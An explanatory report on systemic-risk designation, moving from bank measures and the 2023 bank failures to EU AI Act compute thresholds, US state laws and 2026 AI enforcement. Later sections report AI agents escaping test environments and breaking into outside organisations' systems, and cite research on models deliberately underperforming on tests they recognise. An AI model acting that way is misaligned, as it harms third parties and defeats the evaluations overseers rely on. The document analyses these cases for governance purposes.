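CoVaR measures how badly the financial system does when one bank is in distress. Researchers estimate the system's loss in a very bad week, first assuming the bank has an ordinary week and then assuming it has a very bad one. If the losses are 4% and 7%, the difference, called ΔCoVaR, is 3 percentage points.

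### Why the rankings disagree

Two banks could have the same official score even if one has less capital, because the score covers only the damage a failure would do. SRISK also rises when a bank is short of capital, so it partly measures how likely the bank is to get into trouble.

CoVaR can also mislead because two banks' shares may fall together when both lend to property developers, even if one bank's failure would not hurt the other. Neither measure accounts for how hard a bank would be to replace, and that difficulty is the main reason State Street is on the official list.

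These differences can matter a great deal, as Jiron and colleagues found when using CoVaR more than doubled JPMorgan's surcharge.

Researchers who agree on a ranking of banks may still sort them into different buckets. *Systemic risk measurement* compares the official buckets with buckets based on SRISK and another market measure, and finds that the choice of cut-offs changes the results considerably. Suppose four banks have shortfalls of €100 billion, €40 billion, €35 billion and €10 billion. Only the first is in the upper bucket if the cut-off is the midpoint of the range, €55 billion, but the second is also there if the banks are split into two groups of equal size.

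Market measures also jump in a panic. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) reports that ΔCoVaR rose to 2008 levels early in the pandemic. Surcharges tied to it would have required banks to hold more capital just when it was hardest to raise. Supervisors can still use these measures to find banks they should examine more closely.

### Credit Suisse

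Credit Suisse, one such bank, had been on every list since 2011 and was in the lowest bucket when it collapsed in March 2023. At the end of 2022 its CET1 ratio was 14.1%, well above its requirement, but its shares were worth only about CHF 11 billion, against CHF 45 billion of book equity. On the assumptions in the table, its SRISK was about CHF 34 billion. That was an unreliable warning, since other European banks had survived for years with shares far below book value.

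Credit Suisse's collapse supports the decision to list the bank. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) calls it the most significant failure since 2008. The Swiss central bank lent Credit Suisse as much as CHF 168 billion, more than a fifth of the country's annual output.

Meeting the capital requirements did not keep depositors from leaving. Customer deposits fell by CHF 138 billion in the last quarter of 2022 alone, while the G-SIB surcharge was about CHF 2.5 billion. A much larger surcharge might have reassured some customers, but it could not have replaced the cash that depositors withdrew.

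Designation was also supposed to make rescues unnecessary. Credit Suisse had a resolution plan and a large amount of debt that the authorities could have turned into shares. They relied on ad hoc measures instead, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Post-turmoil bank failure management*. The sale of Credit Suisse to UBS made UBS larger, and UBS moved up a bucket on the next list.

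The bank's capital may still have been useful. In August 2023 UBS gave up the government's CHF 9 billion guarantee against losses without having used it. The case also doesn't show whether the resolution plan would have worked, because nobody tried it. The Financial Stability Board concluded that its resolution framework was still appropriate. But lenders to other G-SIBs have now seen a government choose a different solution even though it had a plan ready.

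### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was not on any list, and its score was far below the cut-off. Yet when it failed in March 2023, the American authorities invoked the systemic risk exception, which lets them waive the usual limits on support from the deposit insurance fund. They protected every deposit there and at Signature Bank, which was about half its size.

Market measures would not have singled out Silicon Valley Bank either. If its shares and Citigroup's had both halved from their end-2022 value, Silicon Valley Bank's SRISK would have been about $9 billion and Citigroup's more than $130 billion.

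The Financial Stability Board concluded that banks outside the global list can still be systemic, and counted First Republic as a third example. First Republic was slightly larger than Silicon Valley Bank and failed seven weeks after it, but the authorities didn't invoke the systemic risk exception. JPMorgan bought the bank and took on all its deposits. The damage from a medium-sized bank's failure seems to depend heavily on how nervous other banks' depositors are at the time and whether a buyer is ready, and a score based on last year's balance sheet can't measure either.

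A longer list would not have solved the problem. A list based on size alone would have needed more than 30 banking groups in the United States to include Signature. A 1% surcharge would have given Silicon Valley Bank about $1.1 billion more capital, but accounting rules let it leave some $15 billion of bond losses out of its capital.

The Financial Stability Board suggested exploring whether more banks should have resolution plans and loss-absorbing debt. Extending these requirements would be better than lengthening the list, because it would prepare the authorities for a bank failure without making them guess which failures would be dangerous.

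### Did designated banks become safer?

The FSB's 2021 evaluation, which predates both failures, is the broadest study of the reforms. It covers surcharges, loss-absorbing debt, closer supervision and resolution planning. The FSB was judging its own work, although it asked six academic experts for advice on the methods and results.

The evaluation mainly compares how much designated banks and other banks changed between the periods before and after the start of 2012. If G-SIBs' capital ratios rise by 4 percentage points and other banks' by 1.5, the estimated effect is 2.5 points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reforms.

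Average capital as a share of risk-weighted assets rose at G-SIBs from about 12% in 2011 to 16% in 2018. It rose by a similar amount at D-SIBs and less at undesignated banks, but most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. As a share of unweighted assets, capital still averaged only about 6% at G-SIBs, compared with more than 7% in every other group.

The results on risk were similar. In the draft version of the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), a market-based estimate of the chance of default fell from 0.9% to 0.6% for G-SIBs but stayed at about 0.9% for D-SIBs and undesignated banks.

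As a rough guide, the Federal Reserve's formula implies that the average G-SIB surcharge of 1.4% should alone cut the chance of failure by almost half, since e^(−1.4 ÷ 2.18) is 0.53. The observed fall is plausible compared with that estimate, but the difference between G-SIBs and the other groups was not statistically significant and could reflect other reforms.

SRISK gives some further support. Relative to GDP, it declined for G-SIBs after the reforms but stayed roughly level for other banks. In 2020 it rose close to its 2008 level for the other banks, but for G-SIBs it rose only to its highest level since 2013. Governments and central banks were supporting the economy at the time, so 2020 did not fully test the banks' own strength.

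G-SIBs have not become much simpler. The average one still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions.

The Financial Stability Board summarises a study by Violon and colleagues of 97 large banks in 22 countries, which found that the most systemically important banks grew more slowly and raised their leverage ratios compared with the others. Goel and colleagues (2021) used the text of documents to identify when G-SIBs began adjusting to the surcharge. The less profitable G-SIBs lowered their scores relative to similar banks, while the more profitable ones kept raising theirs, perhaps because the extra business was worth the extra capital.

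The draft also estimated that the reforms would bring benefits worth 0.30% of GDP at a cost of 0.09%. Even if the benefits were two-thirds smaller, they would still exceed the costs. But the calculation assumes that higher capital ratios make crises less likely, so it isn't evidence that they do.

The economist Martin Hellwig objected in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* that the FSB took too narrow a view of what equity does. A bank with plenty of equity can absorb a loss without selling assets, which protects other holders of those assets even if the bank was never close to failing. A study that measures only the chance of failure would miss this benefit. Hellwig also warned that funding and politics remained obstacles to resolving a large international bank, as the case of Credit Suisse confirmed two years later.

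### Do lenders still expect a rescue?

The FSB used four methods to measure the borrowing advantage that designated banks get from lenders who expect a rescue.

| Evidence | Change since the crisis and its aftermath | Compared with before the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of credit default swaps on designated and other banks | Significantly lower | No significant difference |
| Credit default swap prices compared with a model based on share prices | Lower | Still higher |
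| Returns on bank shares | Lower | No significant difference |
| Bond yields | Mixed results | Mixed results |

The advantage would have shrunk as the panic of 2008 faded even without the reforms, so the second column is weak evidence of their effect. Pre-crisis prices are also a poor benchmark, because investors then underestimated the risk of a bank failing. The safest conclusion is that the reforms had not clearly removed the advantage. The Financial Services Forum disputes that American G-SIBs still have the advantage. The FSB's results give that view some support, since by two of the methods the advantage fell on average in the United States and Europe but not elsewhere.

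Comparing debt within banking groups gives stronger evidence. Most resolution plans would impose losses on the holding company's lenders so that the bank it owns could keep running. If investors expect this to happen, they should charge more to insure the holding company's debt than the bank's. The Financial Stability Board found that the gap between the two prices had widened since 2014, and it persisted during the pandemic.

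Because both companies belong to the same group, the group's size and general health can't easily explain the gap. The evidence supports resolution planning but not the surcharge. It also predates the collapse of Credit Suisse, so it can't show how much investors' views changed afterward.

### Is designation a promise of rescue or a cost?

Designation could help a bank if lenders take it as a sign that the government considers the bank too important to fail. It could also hurt the bank's shareholders, either by requiring more capital or by convincing investors that the authorities now have a way to let the bank fail. Event studies measure unusual price movements around an announcement to try to separate these effects.

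| What investors conclude | Bank's share price | Cost of insuring its debt |
|---|---|---|
| A rescue is more likely | Rises | Falls |
| Extra capital will reduce profits but protect lenders | Falls | Falls |
| A rescue is less likely | Falls | Rises |

The Financial Stability Board's review of these studies found that investors generally reacted to G-SIB designations, new rules and actual bail-ins as if rescues had become less likely. For example, when EU governments agreed on a package of stricter bank rules in 2018, bank shares fell and the cost of insuring bank debt rose, as expected if investors thought rescues were less likely. But the resolution of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 caused no unusual reaction.

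Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015) found that the new rules reduced the value of the banks' shares, but that being named as systemically important partly offset the loss. Investors may therefore have seen designation as both a cost and a sign of official protection.

For American nonbanks, the cost seems to have mattered more. MetLife's shares rose by more than 5% on the day Collyer cancelled its designation.

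Event studies capture only what surprises investors, and many could guess which banks would be on the first list. The FSB also published that list on the same day as its policy measures, so price changes that day can't show whether investors were reacting to the list or the measures.

### Why the surcharge's own effect is hard to isolate

The FSB did not try to separate the surcharges' effect from that of the other reforms. Regulators introduced the surcharges alongside higher general capital requirements, stress tests and liquidity rules, many of which also applied to undesignated banks. If those rules made the comparison banks safer too, the difference between the two groups would understate what the reforms achieved as a whole.

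Designated banks are the largest and most complex, so there is no group of similar banks without a surcharge to compare them with. The 2008 crisis hit many of them especially hard, and they might have rebuilt their capital faster than other banks even without a surcharge. The measured effect also depends on the start date. The evaluation treats 2012 as the start of the reforms, but the surcharge began to apply only in 2016. Some banks adjusted early because they knew it was coming, so a later start date would miss part of the effect.

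Comparing banks just above the cut-off of 130 with those just below it would be more like an experiment, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. But few banks are that close to the cut-off, and some may be below it only because of window dressing.

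## How are AI models designated as posing systemic risk?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also uses the term systemic risk, but for dangers from AI models instead of financial firms. Its rules on systemic risk cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and do many other tasks. A company has extra duties if its model is classed as a systemic risk. Most models enter this class because of how much computation was used to train them, so no official has to decide that they are dangerous.

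The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's wide use, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread as other companies build on the model.

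The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the models classed as posing systemic risk may change as the state of the art advances. A model that was among the best in 2023 could in principle drop out of the class, even though it is as dangerous as it was then.

### The procedure

Under Articles 51 and 52, a model can be classified as posing systemic risk either because of its capabilities or because the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides it should be.

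1. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.
2. The company that developed the model, called the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that the Act expects providers to know before training ends, because training takes so much planning.
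3. The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that the argument must be based on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the model stays in the class.
4. The Commission can designate a model that the provider failed to report. It can also designate one below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.
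5. A provider whose model the Commission designated as equivalent can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.
6. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, these include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), the size and quality of the training data, and whether the model handles text, images or other material. They also include test results, how autonomously the model can act, which tools it can use and how many people use it. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered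 business users in the EU have access to it.

This second route matters because a model trained with relatively little compute can still be powerful or popular. But the criteria have no weights or minimum score, so a provider below the threshold can't calculate whether the Commission will designate its model.

### Working out a model's training compute

Developers usually estimate training compute, the total amount of arithmetic, with a simple formula:

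training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to calculate how to improve it.

Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 20% above the threshold. The table compares it with two real models, using their developers' published figures.

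| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small part of them for each token, which is why its total training compute is so low.

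The Act counts cumulative compute, including later training and the generation of artificial training data. If the invented model had used only 8 trillion tokens, its first stage of training would have taken 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Another 5 × 10^23 operations of fine-tuning would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25, over the threshold, so the provider would have to notify the Commission.

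### How the EU arrived at 10^25

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on all foundation models, a similar category. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had young AI companies that they hoped would compete with American ones.

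Negotiators agreed on a compromise in December 2023 under which providers of all general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, mainly on documentation and copyright, and only providers of the most advanced models would have more. They needed a way to identify the most advanced models, and providers could calculate training compute before releasing a model. That October, an American executive order had used a threshold of 10^26 operations for a reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

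The EU meant its lower figure to capture the leading models of the time. The Commission expected it to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The figure was therefore based on the state of the art in 2023 rather than on the damage a model might do.

The case for using compute is stronger than the case for that particular number. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and therefore with its potential for harm. Regulators can measure it early and check it from outside, and developers can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. A compute threshold also exempts companies that can't afford a very large training run. But Heim and Koessler consider compute a crude proxy. They recommend using it as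 a first filter for finding models that need closer examination, and basing any safety measures on tests of what a model can do.

The Act follows that advice only partly. A provider can contest the classification, but it has to prove its case, and a model that passes the threshold is subject to the full set of extra duties.

### Why critics distrust the threshold

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, makes the best-known case against such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger open model from 2023, within a year. By the formula above, the smaller model took about a fifth as much compute to train.

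Better methods also make a fixed threshold less effective. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later.

The threshold also misses some of the ways developers have found to improve models. A reasoning model does better on hard problems if it works on them for longer, but the Act counts only the computation used to train a model, not what it uses to answer questions. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests, though training DeepSeek-V3 had taken only a third of the computation set as the threshold.

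Compute also doesn't measure how people use a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, considers a model's reach instead. Reach matters more if the danger is that millions of people get the same bad advice than if the danger is one person using a model to design a weapon.

The threshold now covers far more models than it did when negotiators chose it. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by mid-2025, and the number must be considerably higher now. In 2025, the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that there would be between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

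These criticisms support opposite changes to the threshold. If the class should contain only the most advanced models, as the Act's definition implies, the Commission should raise the threshold. But if the concern is whether a model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the Commission should lower it, because that ability takes less compute every year. Raising it to 10^26 would remove many outdated models from the class, along with some that are more capable than the models that worried lawmakers in 2023.

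The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that Parliament or the member states can block. It could also add other thresholds, as it has suggested. As of 27 July 2026, the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still had the original figure. Keeping an imperfect threshold is defensible if the Commission uses its other powers to correct the errors, by accepting good arguments from providers of outdated models and designating dangerous models below 10^25. But both corrections require experts to test models individually, which the threshold was supposed to make less necessary.

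### What providers must do

Article 55 sets four duties for providers of models in the class. They must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it might cause in the EU;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

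Providers can follow a code of practice, which the Commission arranged for independent experts to write, or show that they comply in another way. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate violations or impose fines for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

A later package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, did not delay the systemic-risk duties, which concern the underlying model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Those rules concern how people use AI, for example in hiring.

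Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

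### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission asked how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright duties, which apply to all general-purpose models.

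A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Regnier was responding to questions about OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One had escaped its testing environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In separate tests, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

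The cases may show how far the Act reaches. Some lawyers argue that it does not cover the incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that a model is exempt because they never released it. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in a laboratory, but it is much harder to justify when a model being tested breaks into another company's computers, since the harm is the same whether or not the developer later sells the model.

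The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can't test dozens of models in depth, though it can send questionnaires to their providers.

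### California and New York also look at the developer

Two American states combine a compute threshold with a test of the company's size. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
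| Test of the developer | None | Annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties |
| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

In California, any developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information about it before release and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

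A start-up with $40 million of revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations therefore has only the lighter duties. A large technology company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties under this law, though the EU would presume that its model poses systemic risk.

The revenue test exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in 2025 without selling any product. New York's legislature originally passed a more suitable test, which covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models. The governor's amendments replaced it with California's revenue figure, which made the two laws more consistent.

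### Should the law cover developers instead of models?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that the law should decide which developers to cover, then set rules for all their relevant activities. They suggest covering developers whose total spending on AI research and development passes a threshold, for example $1 billion a year.

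They argue that a developer can cause harm before it releases anything, by letting thieves copy a model or by using a poorly understood one for its own research, and that rules tied to a finished model are poorly suited to these dangers. They also argue that no property of a single model is likely to remain a good trigger for regulation for long, because training methods change too quickly. A company's total spending is more stable, and it separates the largest developers from start-ups and universities.

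If a company trained ten models with 9 × 10^24 operations each, it would use 9 × 10^25 operations in total, but none of the models would reach the compute threshold for the EU's presumption. A spending test would instead cover the company if it spent enough, and the rules would then apply to all ten models.

The incidents of summer 2026 support Ball and Ramakrishnan's first point. Both happened during testing, and the legal dispute in Europe is about whether rules for models apply at that stage. A law that required certain developers to contain their agents at all times would apply both before and after a model goes on the market.

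The main objection to a spending test is that a small developer could build something dangerous. Training a model at the EU threshold cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, far less than $1 billion, and better methods keep lowering the cost of any given capability. The test might miss the company that takes the most risks, especially if that company builds on a powerful model that anyone can download. It might also catch a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software and has no general-purpose model. A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but lawmakers can prevent this by counting affiliates together, as California does for revenue.

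Once anyone can download a model, supervising its original developer does little to control how others use it, so regulators still need to know which models are dangerous.

These objections are a good reason to keep a test for models alongside one for developers, but they do not undermine the argument that security, internal use and testing are better regulated at the company level. The EU's approach also overlaps with company-level regulation, since its duties already fall on the provider and a company can hardly secure one model without securing the computers it uses for the others.

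### Restricting named models without published criteria

The US government took a different approach in 2026, restricting particular models without publishing criteria for choosing them. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access before release, but Lawfare reported that the final version shortened that period. The order stated that it was not intended to create a licensing requirement.

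Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a related model that Anthropic had already released to the public. The measure, which the Brennan Center (2026) described as a ban on foreigners using Fable, led to the model's withdrawal from public access. Both models returned on 1 July.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, no developer can treat such a request as voluntary.

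The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or who has seen it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary preapproval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary and suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had tried to limit the military's use of its models. The Defense Department had separately tried to label the company a "supply chain risk".

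There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on a specific danger. Mythos's hacking abilities were a better reason for concern than the number of operations used to train it, and the government did not have to wait for a threshold to cover the model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

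Without published criteria, a developer can't tell which abilities will lead to a restriction, and the public can't check whether the government treats competitors alike. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. The government could still act quickly, but officials would have to explain why they chose one model and not another.

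## What does financial designation teach about designating AI models?

Several authors have compared designating financial institutions with designating AI models, mostly to borrow a tool from finance. An early example, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), suggests that regulators could require leading AI companies to invest proportionally in safety research, much as they subject systemically important banks to closer scrutiny. The most detailed comparison, Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), proposes an AI counterpart for each of six parts of the post-2008 bank rules.

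| Bank rule | Proposed AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk | More testing, audits and isolation for riskier models |
| The G-SIB list | A list of systemically important AI institutions |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | Controls that tighten when AI capabilities surge |
| Public disclosure | Publishing compute, safety test results and incidents |
| Resolution plans | Plans for shutting down or retiring a model |
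| Central banks' technical expertise | A government unit with machine-learning experts |

Mehta's list would name developers, not models, but Mehta considers the EU's class of models with systemic risk the closest existing precedent.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses the comparison with finance to criticise the AI Act. It argues that research on finance focuses on systemic risk from interactions between firms, while the Act focuses on systemic risk from the capabilities of single models.

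These papers don't compare the two sets of rules provision by provision, so anyone making a detailed comparison has to infer much of it from the rules themselves.

### Measuring harm or measuring inputs

A bank's score estimates how much damage its failure would do. Training compute is an input to a model's development that roughly indicates what the model can do, but not who relies on it. Hacker and colleagues point out that a compute threshold can miss a small model built into critical infrastructure and cover a large one that hardly anyone uses.

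Mehta proposes a measure closer to the bank score:

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 assigned to the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical models.

| | Training compute | Autonomy | Reach | Compute at risk | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
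| Research model | 4 × 10^25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Widely used agent | 8 × 10^24 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No |

The agent scores about seven times as high, yet only the research model is above the EU's threshold. The formula shares a weakness with the bank score, though. If every system became more autonomous at the same rate, the autonomy values would not change. The formula would also give a model in a sealed test environment a score near zero, even if the model might escape. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach value for highly capable models, which seems wise after the break-ins of summer 2026.

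Neither compute nor this formula fully measures the risk when many firms depend on one model. Suppose 100 companies each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance a year of making a €10 million mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of more than five in one year is roughly 1 in 2,000. If all the agents run on the same model and share its flaws, there could be a 1% chance that all 100 fail together and lose €1 billion. The average yearly loss is €10 million in both cases. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) reaches a similar result mathematically, finding that adding more agents does not remove the risk from their shared model.

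A measure should estimate harm for AI as well as for banks. This is harder for AI, because supervisors could take most of the bank indicators from accounts that banks already kept. Testing a model's capabilities directly would be better than counting operations, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

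### A fixed threshold goes wrong in two directions

The Federal Reserve's fixed coefficients raised surcharges as the economy grew. Both sides of the debate agree that some adjustment for growth is possible but disagree about whether it is wise. A fixed compute threshold for AI models is harder to correct because it can be too low for one purpose and too high for another.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If these trends hold, the right way to update a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for.

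| Aim | Yearly change | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only models near the frontier | Multiply by 4 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Cover every model as capable as those of 2023 | Divide by 2.8 | 4.4 × 10^23 |

The first threshold is more than 1,400 times the second, so regulators can't settle the matter by finding a better index.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lean towards the first aim. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target problem, because older models can drop out of the class without becoming any safer. They would define systemic risk by the harm a model can do, then state separately which models have extra duties. American bank law already works roughly this way, so Congress could raise the size threshold to $250 billion without claiming that smaller banks were harmless.

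Falling prices add to the problem. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This decline is in the cost of use, not training, so it mainly affects reach, because a dangerous ability that few people can afford this year may be cheap next year.

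The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

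The Federal Reserve promised in 2015 to review its coefficients and took until 2026 to propose changing them. That delay is a good argument for writing an automatic adjustment into the law. But the Federal Reserve can base such an adjustment on official GDP figures, whereas many AI developers keep their training compute secret.

### What would window dressing look like?

A bank can shrink for two weeks and then grow back, but a developer can't do this with training compute because the total only goes up. Averaging over the year, the main remedy for this among banks, would therefore achieve nothing.

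The nearest equivalents are stopping a training run just below the threshold, relying more on computation when people use the model, and choosing a favourable way to count training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several unsettled questions about counting, such as what to do when a training run fails and restarts from a saved version. Suppose a run of 9 × 10^24 operations fails two-thirds of the way through and restarts from the halfway point. The developer repeats 1.5 × 10^24 operations, and the model crosses the threshold only if these count, which would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25.

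The Commission has closed one loophole by treating everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as development of the same model. The provider therefore can't restart the count by renaming an improved version.

Neither Mehta nor Ball and Ramakrishnan document a developer staying below a compute threshold on purpose. Doing so would be hard to detect, because a developer's notification contains only one compute estimate, rounded to two significant figures, whereas researchers caught banks by comparing December with other months. The companies with the best-known models have little reason to try, since they would lose customers by limiting their compute. Smaller developers whose models would only just pass the threshold are probably the most tempted.

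*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a simulation. When firms could calculate exactly how a regulator would judge them, the share of their conduct close to the legal limit rose from 37% to 41%, and harm to consumers rose by about 15%. Regularly moving the limit reduced the harm but did not reliably stop firms from trying to find it. The simulation shows that such gaming is plausible, but it does not show that AI companies engage in it.

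Replacing compute with capability tests would create a different incentive. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. Mehta also cites research showing that some models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. Bank examiners don't face this second problem, because a derivatives portfolio doesn't behave differently when examined.

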